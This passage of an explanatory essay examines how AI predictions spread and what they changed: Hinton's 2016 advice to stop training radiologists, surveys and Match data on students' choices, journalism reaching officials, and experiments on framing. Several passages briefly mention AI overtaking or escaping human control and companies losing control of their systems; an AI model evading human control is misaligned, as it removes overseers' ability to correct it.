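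Whether this was worth €607 million depends on what the same money would have produced as ordinary grants, which nobody can observe. The Commission evidently thought the platform worth keeping, since it granted it another €38 million to run until 2026.

### Brain simulation after the project

The clearest recent success in brain simulation is a model of an adult fruit fly's brain, which Philip Shiu and colleagues described in Nature in 2024. It has more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million connections. The researchers took the wiring from a map of a real fly's brain, whereas Markram never had such a map for his column. They simplified each neuron so that it only adds up its inputs and fires when they reach a threshold. They switched on the model's taste neurons and predicted which other neurons would respond and which would make the fly feed. When they tested predictions in living flies,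 the results agreed well. These tests validated the model only for feeding and grooming circuits.

In November 2025 the Allen Institute in Seattle and Japanese partners announced a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons, 26 billion connections and 86 regions. It ran on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. The team presented the simulation as a technical milestone. It showed that a computer can run a detailed model of this size, but not that the model perceives or remembers as a mouse does.

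Markram's column had about 10,000 neurons in 2008, and the largest of these models, 17 years later, is about a thousand times bigger. That is one doubling every 20 months, which is close to the pace of Moore's law but much slower than the doubling every five months he needed to keep his promise. If that pace continued, a model with 86 billion neurons would arrive in the late 2040s, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

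## Did Geoffrey Hinton's remark about radiologists change anyone's career?

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who specialize in medical imaging, because AI would soon do better than they could. Because it came with career advice, his prediction could have changed many more people's plans than Markram's ten-year promise, which drew a film-maker to Markram's laboratory for a decade.

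A few students probably chose other careers because of predictions like his. But no survey has isolated the effect of his remark or of any article about it, and American hospitals kept filling nearly all their radiology training posts.

### What Hinton said in Toronto

The economist Joshua Gans was at the machine learning conference in Toronto where Hinton made the remark. He recalls that Hinton spoke with "extraordinary confidence" and that nobody pushed back, although Hinton shared the stage with two other leading AI researchers, Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio.

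*Is the Singularity Near?*, a page on the teaching website MRI Questions, quotes Hinton's remark at length. He compared a working radiologist to the cartoon coyote that has run over the edge of a cliff but hasn't looked down. He said it was "just completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, because it would get a lot more experience. He added, "It might be ten years but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

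In the remark, Hinton predicted that AI would outperform radiologists in five or perhaps ten years, and advised that people stop training radiologists immediately. Gans takes the prediction to be about diagnosing from images, which was within Hinton's expertise. The advice also depended on what else radiologists do and how many scans patients would need, and Hinton was not an expert on either.

The advice makes more sense given how long radiologists train. Training takes five years after medical school, plus one or two more to subspecialize, according to a radiology trainee writing in The New Republic (2024). A doctor who started in 2016 would have finished the first five years in 2021, just as Hinton's main estimate ran out, with decades of work still ahead. If AI had taken over the whole job by then, that training would have been largely wasted. But if hospitals had followed the advice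 and Hinton had been wrong, they would have been short of radiologists for years, because replacements take so long to train.

### From the stage to the New Yorker

The remark reached a much wider readership in April 2017 through *AI versus MD*, a New Yorker article about automated diagnosis by Siddhartha Mukherjee, a physician and Pulitzer-winning author. Hinton repeated the coyote comparison to Mukherjee and again said five years, then added, "It might be ten years." Mukherjee printed both figures, taking more care with Hinton's fallback date than the BBC's headline had taken with Markram's "if".

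The article also explained why Hinton cared about diagnosis, in a passage about his family that Health Imaging's *AI think piece* quotes. While he was developing his algorithms, doctors found that his wife had advanced pancreatic cancer. They also told his son he had a malignant melanoma, but a biopsy showed it was a far less serious cancer. Like Markram's long working days in the Seed profile, this history may win a reader's trust, but it isn't evidence for the date Hinton predicted.

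*The Machine Will See You Now*, a post on the investor blog AVC, describes Mukherjee as exploring whether machines would replace radiologists or help them, and quotes his closing thought that the greatest rewards might come from "knowing together". *AI think piece*, in the trade publication Radiology Business, called Mukherjee's article a must-read for people in medical imaging.

Some later versions of the remark were stronger. USF Health's *Algorithms vs Physicians*, which cites the New Yorker, says Hinton was convinced that radiology as a human endeavour would be obsolete in a decade "at the longest". That differs from his claim that machines would do better, and his "might be ten years" did not set an upper limit. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* says he predicted that within five years AI would do everything radiologists can do.

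Hinton was also one of several prominent people making such predictions. The radiologist Curtis Langlotz places the peak of the hype in 2016 (*Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Radiologists?*, 2019). That year an article in the New England Journal of Medicine predicted that machine learning would displace much of radiologists' work, and the founder of Google's deep learning project told The Economist that AI would replace radiologists sooner than their executive assistants. Students could also hear the opposite view. In November 2016 Keith Dreyer of Massachusetts General Hospital told a large radiology meeting that AI would strengthen the profession (RSNA, *Evolution of Machine Learning Will Strengthen Radiology*, 2016).

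### What medical students told researchers

The most alarming survey result comes from the UK, where 49% of the medical students who replied agreed that AI made them less likely to consider a career in radiology, and 27% disagreed. *Attitudes and perceptions of UK medical students towards artificial intelligence and radiology* (Sit, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2020) drew on 484 replies from students at 19 of the country's 34 medical schools, recruited through the schools and social media. But it did not report how many had been interested in radiology to begin with. A student who had always wanted to be a surgeon could have agreed without changing any plans.

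A smaller Brazilian survey looked separately at students who had considered radiology. For *Impact of artificial intelligence on the choice of radiology as a specialty*, Brandes, D’Ippolito and colleagues (2020) emailed 360 randomly chosen students in São Paulo in February 2019, and 101 replied. Of the 26 who had ever considered radiology, 11 had since dropped the idea because of AI and seven for other reasons. Those 11 were 42% of the interested students but only 11% of everyone who replied. The sample is small, and the researchers note that up to 70% of medical students change direction by the end of their course anyway.

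A Canadian survey of 322 students found a weaker effect. According to Sit and colleagues, AI discouraged one-sixth of those interested in radiology from applying for a training post. These students worried more that AI would reduce the number of jobs than that it would replace radiologists completely. In an American survey across 32 medical schools, AI also deterred one-sixth of the students who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI deters one-sixth of medical students from pursuing radiology, survey finds*.

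In Saudi Arabia, AI seems to have attracted some students to radiology and put others off. For *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (2020), Bin Dahmash, Alabdulkareem and colleagues surveyed 476 students at three medical schools in Riyadh in April 2019. Radiology was among the top three choices of 125 students, and 139 said it would have been if they ignored AI, a difference the researchers did not find statistically significant. Their detailed figures imply that AI led 32 students to drop radiology from their top three and 18 to add it.

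Two surveys of German-speaking students are easy to misread as evidence that AI deters students from radiology. In the first, 83% of 263 students in Germany rejected the idea that AI would replace radiologists. Bin Dahmash and colleagues list it among studies in which AI put students off radiology, but Sit and colleagues point out that it did not examine career intentions. The second, *Counting coins in the dark* (2025), by Seng, Breit and colleagues, surveyed 1,184 students in Germany, Austria and Switzerland in January 2024. Its abstract states that AI discouraged 33% of them from a career in radiology, but the survey question was about why medical students in general avoid the field, so the students were partly guessing about one another. More of them, 62%, chose too little patient contact as a reason. The response rate was only 1.7%.

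### Why the surveys can't isolate Hinton's effect

The surveys measured reactions to AI, not to Hinton's remark. None compared students who had heard the remark with similar students who hadn't, or questioned the same people before and after 2016. A student who feared for the future of radiology could have acquired that fear from the New England Journal of Medicine, from a lecturer or from using AI.

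Bin Dahmash and colleagues came closest to tracing the influence, because they asked students where they had heard opinions about AI and radiology. Among the 139 students who would have ranked radiology in their top three without AI, the most common source was radiologists they had met in hospitals, mentioned by 41. Radiology conferences had the most influence on the students who mentioned them. The radiologists may have been repeating Hinton's prediction or arguing against it. Sit and colleagues blame "certain ardent proponents of AI, aided by popular media" for students' fears, but their survey did not test this.

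The most direct testimony comes from the trainee in The New Republic, who was in college when Hinton spoke and reports knowing "at least a few people" who chose other careers "because of these predictions". This account is believable but second-hand, and the predictions it mentions include the many articles of the late 2010s as well as Hinton's remark. Other students drew the opposite conclusion. In KevinMD's *This medical student wants to be a radiologist* (2018), a student looks forward to being "at the forefront of the radiology paradigm shift".

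### Did fewer students apply?

Application figures show what students did, which may differ from what they told a survey. In the United States, medical graduates compete for specialist training posts through a national process called the Match. The figures below come from *Matching Plan Committee Notification*, by the Association of Program Directors in Radiology (APDR).

| Match year | Diagnostic radiology posts | Posts per 100 applicants | Posts left unfilled |
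|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,099 | 55 | 10 |
| 2019 | 1,117 | 61 | 18 |
| 2020 | 1,146 | 64 | 35 |
| 2021 | 1,139 | 60 | 17 |
| 2022 | 1,155 | 53 | 1 |
| 2023 | 1,176 | 50 | 0 |
| 2024 | 1,186 | 52 | 4 |
| 2025 | 1,230 | 57 | 20 |

Dividing the number of posts by the ratio of posts to applicants gives about 2,000 applicants in 2018 and 1,790 in 2020, a fall of about 10%. Fear of AI may explain part of the fall, since these students applied after Hinton's remark and Mukherjee's article, and the surveys from 2019 found widespread worry about AI.

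The years before and after fit that explanation less well. Futela, Malhotra and colleagues, in *Recent Trends in Diagnostic Radiology Application and Match Rates*, found that competition for places rose sharply between 2016 and 2018, when the prediction was new. After 2020 the number of applicants grew by nearly a third in three years, although the remark was still famous. Radiology had also been unpopular before Hinton's remark. In *May the Match Be Ever In Your Favor* (2015), Junzi Shi, a new trainee, reported the lowest number of applicants in 15 years.

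The number of radiology applicants has fallen again since 2023. By the 2026 cycle it was down 15.5%, while the number of applicants to all specialties had dropped by only about 2%. ChatGPT came out shortly before the decline began, so renewed fear of AI is one possible cause. Another is that radiology was unusually hard to get into in 2023. Only 67% of applicants won a place that year, according to Radiology Business' *Match Day 2025* (2025), which could have led later students to choose a safer specialty.

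Hinton's remark could have changed individual careers without noticeably changing the size of the profession. Marit Health's *The Radiology Shortage AI Was Supposed to Prevent* claims that medical students believed him and stopped applying, causing today's shortage of radiologists. The Match figures contradict this. From 2018 to 2025, programmes offered 9,248 posts and left 105 unfilled, or about 1%, so the number of posts, not the number of applicants, limited how many radiologists the country trained. If Hinton frightened a student away, somebody else almost always took the place. His remark could still have reduced the supply if it persuaded hospitals to create fewer posts, but the number of posts grew by 12% over the period.

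### What had happened to radiologists by 2026

By 2026, the later date Hinton had given, American radiologists were in great demand. In *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (2026), Marco Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that their number had grown by about 10% in ten years. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 jobs, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. An ageing population and wider health insurance also increased the demand for imaging, so the shortage does not prove that AI reads scans badly.

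How well AI reads scans is harder to judge. Gans quotes the writer Deena Mousa, who found in 2025 that most radiology models looked for a single condition in one type of image, such as nodules in a chest scan. A radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover a modest part of a day's work. Langlotz described the same problem in 2019, pointing to a catalogue of nearly 20,000 terms for disorders and imaging findings. A model can match a specialist on common chest conditions and still miss a rare disease that the specialist would recognize.

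Mousa's description is more than a year old, and newer models may be much more general. Many narrow tools were already available. The New Republic counted nearly 1,000 AI medical devices with US approval in 2024, and at least 76% of them, or about 750, were for radiology. That is far more than the hundred or so that Hinton mentioned in a 2026 interview. But approval doesn't mean that a tool outperforms a radiologist or that hospitals use it, and the trainee's workstation had only one rudimentary AI package.

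Almost ten years after his remark, Hinton himself doesn't think the change he expected has happened. In Big Technology's June 2026 interview, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, he says that AI will do nearly all scan reading "in the end", and that he was "way early". Slow adoption does not fully settle his original claim, because AI could be better than people at reading scans before hospitals let it do so alone.

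### Why automating a task need not remove a job

Radiologists spend about a third of their time on diagnosis, according to Gans. They also supervise scans, discuss results with other doctors, teach, and sometimes carry out procedures. If AI took over all the diagnosis and nothing else changed, the same number of patients would need about two-thirds as many radiologists.

The number of patients changes too. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that caseloads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025. If the remaining work grows in step with the number of cases, the need for radiologists becomes

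2/3 × 1.25 ≈ 0.83

or 83% of the original number. With 50% more cases, hospitals would need as many radiologists as before, even though none of them diagnosed anything. The outcome depends on how much of the job AI can do and how strongly demand responds when scans become cheaper.

Hinton now accepts both points. He told Big Technology that health care is "elastic", meaning that people use more of it when it costs less, so faster reading led to more scans. But he does not expect cheaper call-centre service to create much extra demand.

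Hinton also admitted that he had not known enough about what radiologists do. He had based his idea of the work on a former student, a qualified doctor who "didn't particularly like people" and took a job only interpreting scans. This supports the view of John Mongan, a radiologist and AI expert at the University of California, San Francisco, who argues in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy* that the forecasters "understood computer vision but didn't really understand radiology".

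Rules also slow the change. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Gans adds that private insurers are wary of automated diagnosis because one faulty system could harm many patients at once. These barriers could disappear faster than the job's other tasks, so they protect radiologists less reliably than those tasks do.

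### Hinton's correction and Gans's partial defence

Hinton began revising his position long before 2026. Langlotz cites a 2018 medical journal article by Hinton as an example of experts changing their minds. In 2023, according to The New Republic, Hinton predicted that AI would take another 10 or 15 years to match radiologists. His best-known correction came in May 2025, when he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. AuntMinnie reports that he said he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected a combination of AI and a radiologist to interpret most medical images, making radiologists more efficient and accurate.

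The correction fits his prediction better than his advice. "Deep learning is going to do better" can reasonably refer to images alone, but telling people to stop training radiologists only makes sense if the rest of a radiologist's job doesn't matter. In 2026 he also played down how public the remark had been, calling it "just a lecture at a hospital". He did say it at a hospital, as he told Mukherjee, but he also said it on a conference stage and to a writer for the New Yorker.

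Gans defends Hinton only in part. He calls the prediction "extraordinarily poor on the face of it", but he found the reasoning compelling when he heard it and thinks AI has changed radiology in the direction Hinton expected. The advice was the larger mistake. *Prediction Machines*, which Gans co-wrote, had concluded that people would keep at least five roles in medical imaging in the short and medium term, including choosing the image and overriding the machine. It left open whether radiologists or other specialists would fill them.

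Gans also compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine. Their job looked unusually exposed to AI, so he takes their survival as a reassuring sign for other workers. But radiologists still read most scans, so their high pay is only weak evidence of what would happen to them or anyone else if AI did most of the diagnosis.

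## How have portraits of today's AI leaders reached governments and investors?

Students mostly heard Hinton's remark about radiologists secondhand, and nobody knows how many acted on it. His later warnings about AI reached British ministers within weeks, and one of them confirmed in writing that they had met him. Such records make recent cases easier to trace. They also show that officials often dealt with researchers directly, so an article about a researcher was at most one influence among several.

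A link between an article and a decision counts as documented here if an official or funder cited the article or said they had read it. It is plausible if the timing and subject fit but nobody has confirmed it, and unsupported if the article came too late or the official or funder acted on something else. By this standard, officials have most clearly used journalistic investigations that lowered trust in Sam Altman of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

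### Nick Bostrom and Elon Musk's grants

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in his best-selling book *Superintelligence* that an AI far more capable than people might drive humanity to extinction. *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom (Khatchadourian, 2015), describes him blending his lunch into a purple-green drink and wearing an ankle band with contact details for the company that will freeze his body when he dies.

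Khatchadourian gives readers a wide range of dates for human-level AI. Bostrom rarely makes concrete predictions, but the median answer in his poll of AI researchers gave even odds of human-level AI by 2050. Rich Sutton put the chance at 25% by 2030, with a 10% chance that it would never arrive. Hinton said, "No sooner than 2070." Oren Etzioni, who ran a large AI research institute, said nobody responsible would predict anything remotely like it within five to ten years. Unlike Darrach, who left his more cautious experts anonymous in Life, Khatchadourian names his and lets them argue. He also calls the surveys unscientific.

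The profile can't have influenced Elon Musk's donations, because it reports them. Musk had already pledged $10 million for research on AI safety, and Bostrom's institute had received $1.5 million from him. Bostrom's book may well have influenced the gifts, since Musk had recommended it on Twitter, where he called AI "Potentially more dangerous than nukes".

In 2013 DeepMind, a British company that set out to build a general AI, published a test in which its system learned seven Atari games with no instruction except to improve its score. The system beat all earlier programs at six of the games and was better than people at three. Google bought the company weeks later, reportedly for half a billion dollars. Google had a published test to examine as well as a founder to believe in, though the timing doesn't prove that the test persuaded it to buy.

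The profile also describes that founder, Demis Hassabis, speaking at the Royal Society in London. He called DeepMind an "Apollo Program" that would solve intelligence and then "use it to solve everything else", including disease and climate change. He gave no date, and he acknowledged that his system failed at tasks that need long-range planning or knowledge of the world.

Bostrom could reach officials without the New Yorker profile. He had already travelled to Washington to address a presidential commission, and in May 2016 his institute and three allied groups submitted written evidence to British MPs, as the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) records. *From The New Yorker* (Conn, 2015) recommended the profile to readers of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group with Bostrom on its advisory board. This shows that campaigners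 found the article useful, but not that any official read it.

In 2016 President Barack Obama told Wired that he wasn't worried about machines taking over, according to Splinter's *President Obama is worried about robots taking your job, not your life*.

### Hinton leaves Google

In May 2023 the New York Times reported that Hinton had left Google and could now speak freely about the dangers of AI. A few days later he told the Guardian that requests to talk were arriving every two minutes and that he was going to share his views with the White House, Musk and Senator Bernie Sanders, as Royle (2023) recounts in *‘Godfather of A.I.’ says Elon Musk and the White House have asked*. He didn't expect to be much help. "I'm not a policy guy," he said, and he could see no simple solution.

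The Times story may have prompted those requests, but so may Hinton's resignation, which other outlets also covered. Other AI events were also happening around that time. Brooke Gladstone, in WNYC Studios' *How the AI Senate Hearing Missed the Mark*, recalls that more than a thousand experts and technology leaders had called for a six-month pause at the end of March, and that the Senate held a hearing on AI about two weeks after Hinton left. On 4 May, the day Royle published her article, the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic met officials at the White House.

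The British government was asked in a parliamentary question on 9 May 2023 how it assessed the worries of Hinton and of staff at Google and Microsoft. The question cited a New York Times report of 7 April. Viscount Camrose, a minister, replied on 22 May that he and the Secretary of State had met Hinton that month to discuss AI's risks and the role of government. Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records, carries the exchange under the title *Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

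Reporting in the Times reached Parliament, but the article mentioned in the question came out more than three weeks before the story about Hinton's departure. Camrose did not say what had led to the meeting or announce any change as a result of it. He mainly described a plan for regulation that the government had published in March.

Peers repeatedly cited Hinton when the House of Lords debated AI that July. Parallel Parliament's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records one peer as saying that the "Godfathers of AI", a nickname from the headlines for researchers such as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, now thought AI might be able to disempower humanity within five to 20 years. Viscount Chandos noted that other peers had already mentioned Hinton, and quoted him as saying that humanity might be "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence".

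In the 2015 Bostrom profile, Hinton had put human-level AI no earlier than 2070. The peers heard a forecast of five to 20 years from 2023, or 2028 to 2043, which is at least 27 years earlier. The comparison is rough because the two forecasts describe somewhat different events, but a listener who knew both would have learned that Hinton changes his mind when systems improve and that his dates can move by decades.

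Baroness Stowell, whose committee had just begun an inquiry into language models, did not defer to him. She wanted to "separate hype from reality" and warned the House against both the technology companies' "rosy outlook" and "doom-saying about the imminent collapse of civilisation", as Parallel Parliament (2023) records.

Rothman's New Yorker profile of Hinton appeared in November 2023, after all these events and after Britain had hosted an international summit on AI safety. It mentions an earlier contact with officials that went less well. In the text that Scanlan annotated, a Canadian intelligence agency sends Hinton a long note, and he replies, "Snowden is my hero."

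When Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, he told Nobel Prize Outreach he hoped it would make people take his fears about AI more seriously. In November 2025 he and Sanders discussed AI on stage at Georgetown University, according to The Georgetown Voice's *Do you think that is what Mr. Musk and Mr. Bezos had* (2025). The prize and his personal contact with Sanders make it even harder to isolate the effect of any one article.

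### Daniel Kokotajlo and the vice president

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a much earlier date than Hinton. In April 2025 he and his colleagues published "AI 2027", a detailed story about how AI might overtake people. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), a syndicated New York Times article, quotes his prediction that AI systems would be "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so".

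Six weeks later the Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo. A transcript, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), preserves the newspaper's headline, "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination", which omits Kokotajlo's "or so". The next day the Times ran an article headlined "Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Anytime Soon". *Radically unpredictable times* (UCSF NeuroAI Lab, 2025) lists the two together as "radically contrastive". Someone who received only one of the links would have missed this contrast, which a regular reader of the paper would have seen.

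Douthat interviewed Vice President JD Vance the same month. Vance said he had read Kokotajlo's paper but had not listened to the podcast portrait. Senior officials rarely say so plainly what they have read.

Douthat still mattered as the journalist, because he asked Vance whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance replied that he didn't know, since China might not pause too. Kokotajlo's supporters could take some comfort that he hadn't dismissed the idea. Vance was much less worried about the economy. Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously* complains that when Douthat asked how people would cope with feeling obsolete, Vance just said that productivity is good. The scenario had reached the vice president without giving him its authors' sense of urgency.

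### Altman's warnings and the investigations of him

Altman was talking about both the promise and the dangers of AI long before ChatGPT. In Tad Friend's 2016 New Yorker profile, he said that one of the ways he and his friends imagined the world ending was an AI attacking people. He gave no date, but said that he kept guns, gold and gas masks.

In May 2023 a Senate subcommittee invited Sam Altman to testify. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, said in his opening statement that the senators wanted Altman there because he had been constructive in "calling attention to the pitfalls as well as the promise" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024). Blumenthal did not say where he had come across those warnings. Senator Josh Hawley said the hearing could not have taken place a year earlier, because the technology had not yet "burst into public consciousness". That suggests ChatGPT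 did more than any profile to bring Altman to the Senate.

Three years later, a committee of the House of Representatives wrote to Altman for a very different reason. In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz had published a New Yorker investigation of more than 16,000 words under a headline about whether he could be trusted. Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026) credits Altman for giving them numerous interviews. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) summarizes their main evidence, memos by OpenAI staff that the reporters called "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Two of those staff, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, later left to found AI companies. They now have a commercial interest in Altman's reputation, but they compiled the memos while they worked with him.

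The investigation is still a portrait of Altman. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz says he and Farrow compared Altman to Robert Oppenheimer, who led the development of the atomic bomb, because Altman constantly makes the comparison himself. Lehrer had used Markram's character to make a forecast more believable, but Marantz and Farrow used Altman's to raise doubts about his power.

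The House Oversight Committee (2026) sent its letter a month later. Its chairman, James Comer, was investigating whether executives use money from nonprofits to raise the value of companies they hold shares in. He cited a Wall Street Journal report that Altman had proposed an OpenAI investment of about $500 million in Helion, a nuclear fusion company. Altman had put $375 million of his own money into Helion in 2021. The deal would have valued the company at about $35 billion, more than six times its previous value.

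At that price, $500 million buys only about 1.4% of Helion:

0.5 ÷ 35 ≈ 0.014

But a purchase on those terms would have set a much higher price for everyone else's shares, including Altman's. Comer asked for a briefing and for documents going back to 2015. His letter sets out concerns, and he had reached no finding against Altman.

Five of the letter's nine footnotes cite the Journal's investigation, two cite Reuters and none cite the New Yorker. The letter takes the dates of Altman's employment from his online Forbes profile. The New Yorker article may have helped make Altman's conduct a political issue, but the committee quoted a report whose amounts and dates it could check.

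Other members of Congress had used journalism in the same way. A letter to Altman from two Democrats, Warren and Trahan, cites press reports about how OpenAI's board dismissed him in 2023 and how he regained control. In a letter to OpenAI, U.S. senators cited a Vox article about the company's agreements with departing staff and a Times report about a hacking incident. They then asked whether OpenAI lets independent experts test its systems before release.

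These documents may make critical journalism look more influential than admiring profiles. Officials who make an accusation in writing need a source, so they cite the article in a footnote. But an official who reads a flattering profile and decides that the founder is brilliant can invite the founder to a meeting without citing anything. The profile may have mattered just as much, even though it leaves no record for a researcher to find.

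| Article | Decision or action | Link |
|---|---|---|
| New Yorker on Bostrom, 2015 | Musk's grants for AI safety | Unsupported: the gifts came first |
| New York Times on AI risk, April 2023 | Question in the British Parliament | Documented |
| New York Times on Hinton's departure, May 2023 | Requests from the White House; meeting with British ministers | Plausible |
| New Yorker on Hinton, November 2023 | The same | Unsupported: the profile came later |
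| New York Times interview with Kokotajlo, 2025 | Vance considers "AI 2027" | Unsupported: he read the scenario, not the interview |
| New Yorker on Altman, April 2026 | House inquiry into conflicts of interest | Plausible: published a month before, but not cited |
| Wall Street Journal on Altman, April 2026 | The same | Documented |

### Why a profile now matters less to the people in power

Rosenblatt and Markram needed public money, and press attention was useful to the agencies that paid them. Today's best-known subjects run companies with their own money and audiences. They write essays, appear on podcasts and testify under oath. Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, testified before Blumenthal's subcommittee in July 2023. Kokotajlo runs a small nonprofit, but he too can present his ideas without a profile writer. On a Lawfare podcast, he discussed a proposal for the United States and China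 to be far more open with each other about their AI research.

Time chose the "Architects of AI" as its Person of the Year for 2025 and put Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and others on the cover. Such an honour mostly confirms power its subjects already have. The cover would be a weak explanation for a government consulting one of them in 2026, because governments had been consulting them for years.

Recent portraits and interviews also give deadlines, which Hassabis's 2015 promise did not. In April 2025 Hassabis told the television programme 60 Minutes that AI might help to end disease within about a decade. A month later Amodei told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs in one to five years. Both men were already speaking to officials directly, so a minister who repeats one of these figures may not have got it from the press.

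Large investors need a profile even less. They can ask for the company's accounts, see a private demonstration and question the founder, so an article is more likely to start a conversation than to decide whether they invest. In a podcast about the 2026 investigation, Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) discuss how Altman himself sells OpenAI's products to investors, the public, regulators and world leaders. Small investors are more like ordinary magazine readers, because they seldom get to question anyone.

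### Do warnings work as advertising?

Unlike Rosenblatt and Markram, the heads of AI companies warn about their own products. Critics suspect that these warnings are a form of marketing. A warning that a system might escape human control also implies that the system is extremely powerful, and customers or investors may pay more attention to the power than to the danger. Amodei's figure for office jobs, for example, is a warning to graduates about unemployment, but employers can also read it as an estimate of how much work the product might do.

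Blumenthal's opening statement is the best evidence that warnings bring rewards. He said Altman's candour about the pitfalls had helped earn him his invitation to the hearing, the first in a series meant to "write the rules of AI". A company can benefit a great deal from being present when senators discuss how to regulate it. Stowell made a related point in the Lords when she remarked how convenient it was for "the big tech bros" that so few people understood what was going on.

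Altman's later testimony also gives the critics some support. According to Fortune (2025), he mentioned AI safety dozens of times before the Senate in 2023, but the subject was absent when he returned in May 2025. By then nearly 20% of OpenAI's staff worked in sales, and half of those who had once focused on long-term risks had left by the previous summer. If he had warned only because the risk worried him, he had little reason to stop as the systems grew more capable. But he may have become more confident that OpenAI could manage the risk, or adapted his message to senators who were now more interested in competing with China. The change shows that he adjusts what he says to the occasion, but it doesn't show that his earlier warnings were insincere.

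The main reply is that some people who warn about AI have given something up. Hinton left Google to speak freely. He had no product to sell, and he told the Guardian that Google was behaving as responsibly as anyone could expect of a company under capitalism. But he was 75 and could afford to leave. Fortune (2024) recounts that he had sold Google his company and then worked there for ten years.

Kokotajlo took a bigger risk. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of his co-authors, describes his 2024 break with OpenAI as a "dramatic split". He refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later backed down and let former employees keep their shares. His group now depends on public attention, so he too gains from being alarming, but he would not have risked most of his family's wealth to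 advertise OpenAI.

Bostrom is even harder to accuse of marketing, because he was writing about the dangers of superintelligent machines in the 1990s, when there was no AI boom to promote and his readers were mostly fellow enthusiasts for radical technology.

These examples clear the individuals, but the charge still stands against chief executives who warn about AI and keep selling it. Even a sincere warning can promote the technology. Hinton may be entirely honest and still make Google's technology sound more impressive than an advertisement could. After he resigned, one expert told the Science Media Centre, which supplies journalists with scientists' comments, that some talk of AI's dangers to humanity "could be regarded as hype". It was hype if it overstated what the evidence showed about the systems, whatever the speaker's motive.

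Warnings can also become a burden for the chief executives who make them, because politicians can quote them back as commitments. Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta about reports that their companies were losing control of their systems. "In the interest of humanity, stand by your word," he told them, according to Common Dreams.

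## How far do such articles change what the public believes?

Ordinary readers leave no record of how an article changed their beliefs, so researchers have to ask them, ideally before and after they read it. Experiments have found that a few paragraphs about AI can noticeably shift people's opinions, at least when they are surveyed right afterward. But these experiments used short texts, news items or a talk rather than full-length profiles, and the best test of whether the speaker matters found almost no difference.

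Most research on public attitudes to AI doesn't test persuasion. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies. Nearly 60% relied on surveys, and only 12.4% on survey experiments, in which researchers randomly assign what participants read. Human-level AI, the subject of the boldest profiles, was almost absent from the empirical studies.

### Progress or threat

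Most of the relevant experiments test framing, which means emphasizing some aspects of a subject over others. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. Two groups read that AI saves energy, two read that it uses a lot, and a control group read neither. Everyone then answered questions on scales from −100 to 100.

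| Question | Change after positive text | Change after negative text |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI help the environment? | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Should AI companies face stricter environmental rules? | −4.2 (not statistically significant) | +5.4 |
| Should government subsidize AI-controlled heating and cooling? | +15.4 | −6.3 |

These are large changes in belief for one short text, since the control group's average on the first question was only 8.5. Support for regulation moved much less. The negative text raised it by less than a fifth as much as it lowered belief in AI's environmental benefits. Although the negative text was only about energy, it also lowered people's expectations of what AI would do for humanity by 10.5 points.

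Readers of every version rated themselves less informed about AI and the environment than the control group did. Many probably had no firm opinion to start with, so their answers would be easy to shift and perhaps as easy to shift back.

Some critics worry that warnings about human extinction distract people from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found no such effect. They ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a Zurich research initiative. Participants' concern about present problems stayed high even after dramatic warnings.

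### Does it matter who is speaking?

Brodeur and colleagues also varied the source, attributing the text to a scientist for some participants and to a journalist for others. The positive text raised belief in AI's environmental benefits by 20.4 points when it came from a scientist and 20.7 when it came from a journalist. The negative text lowered it by 28.4 points with a scientist as the source and 30.4 with a journalist. The source made a difference to only one of the many outcomes they measured, people's interest in an AI-enabled fridge, and with so many outcomes that could easily be chance.

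This is evidence that a scientist's job title adds little to a short message. The experiment doesn't test charisma, because it compared two occupations rather than a celebrated person with an unknown one, and its messages were too short to include the personal details found in a profile.

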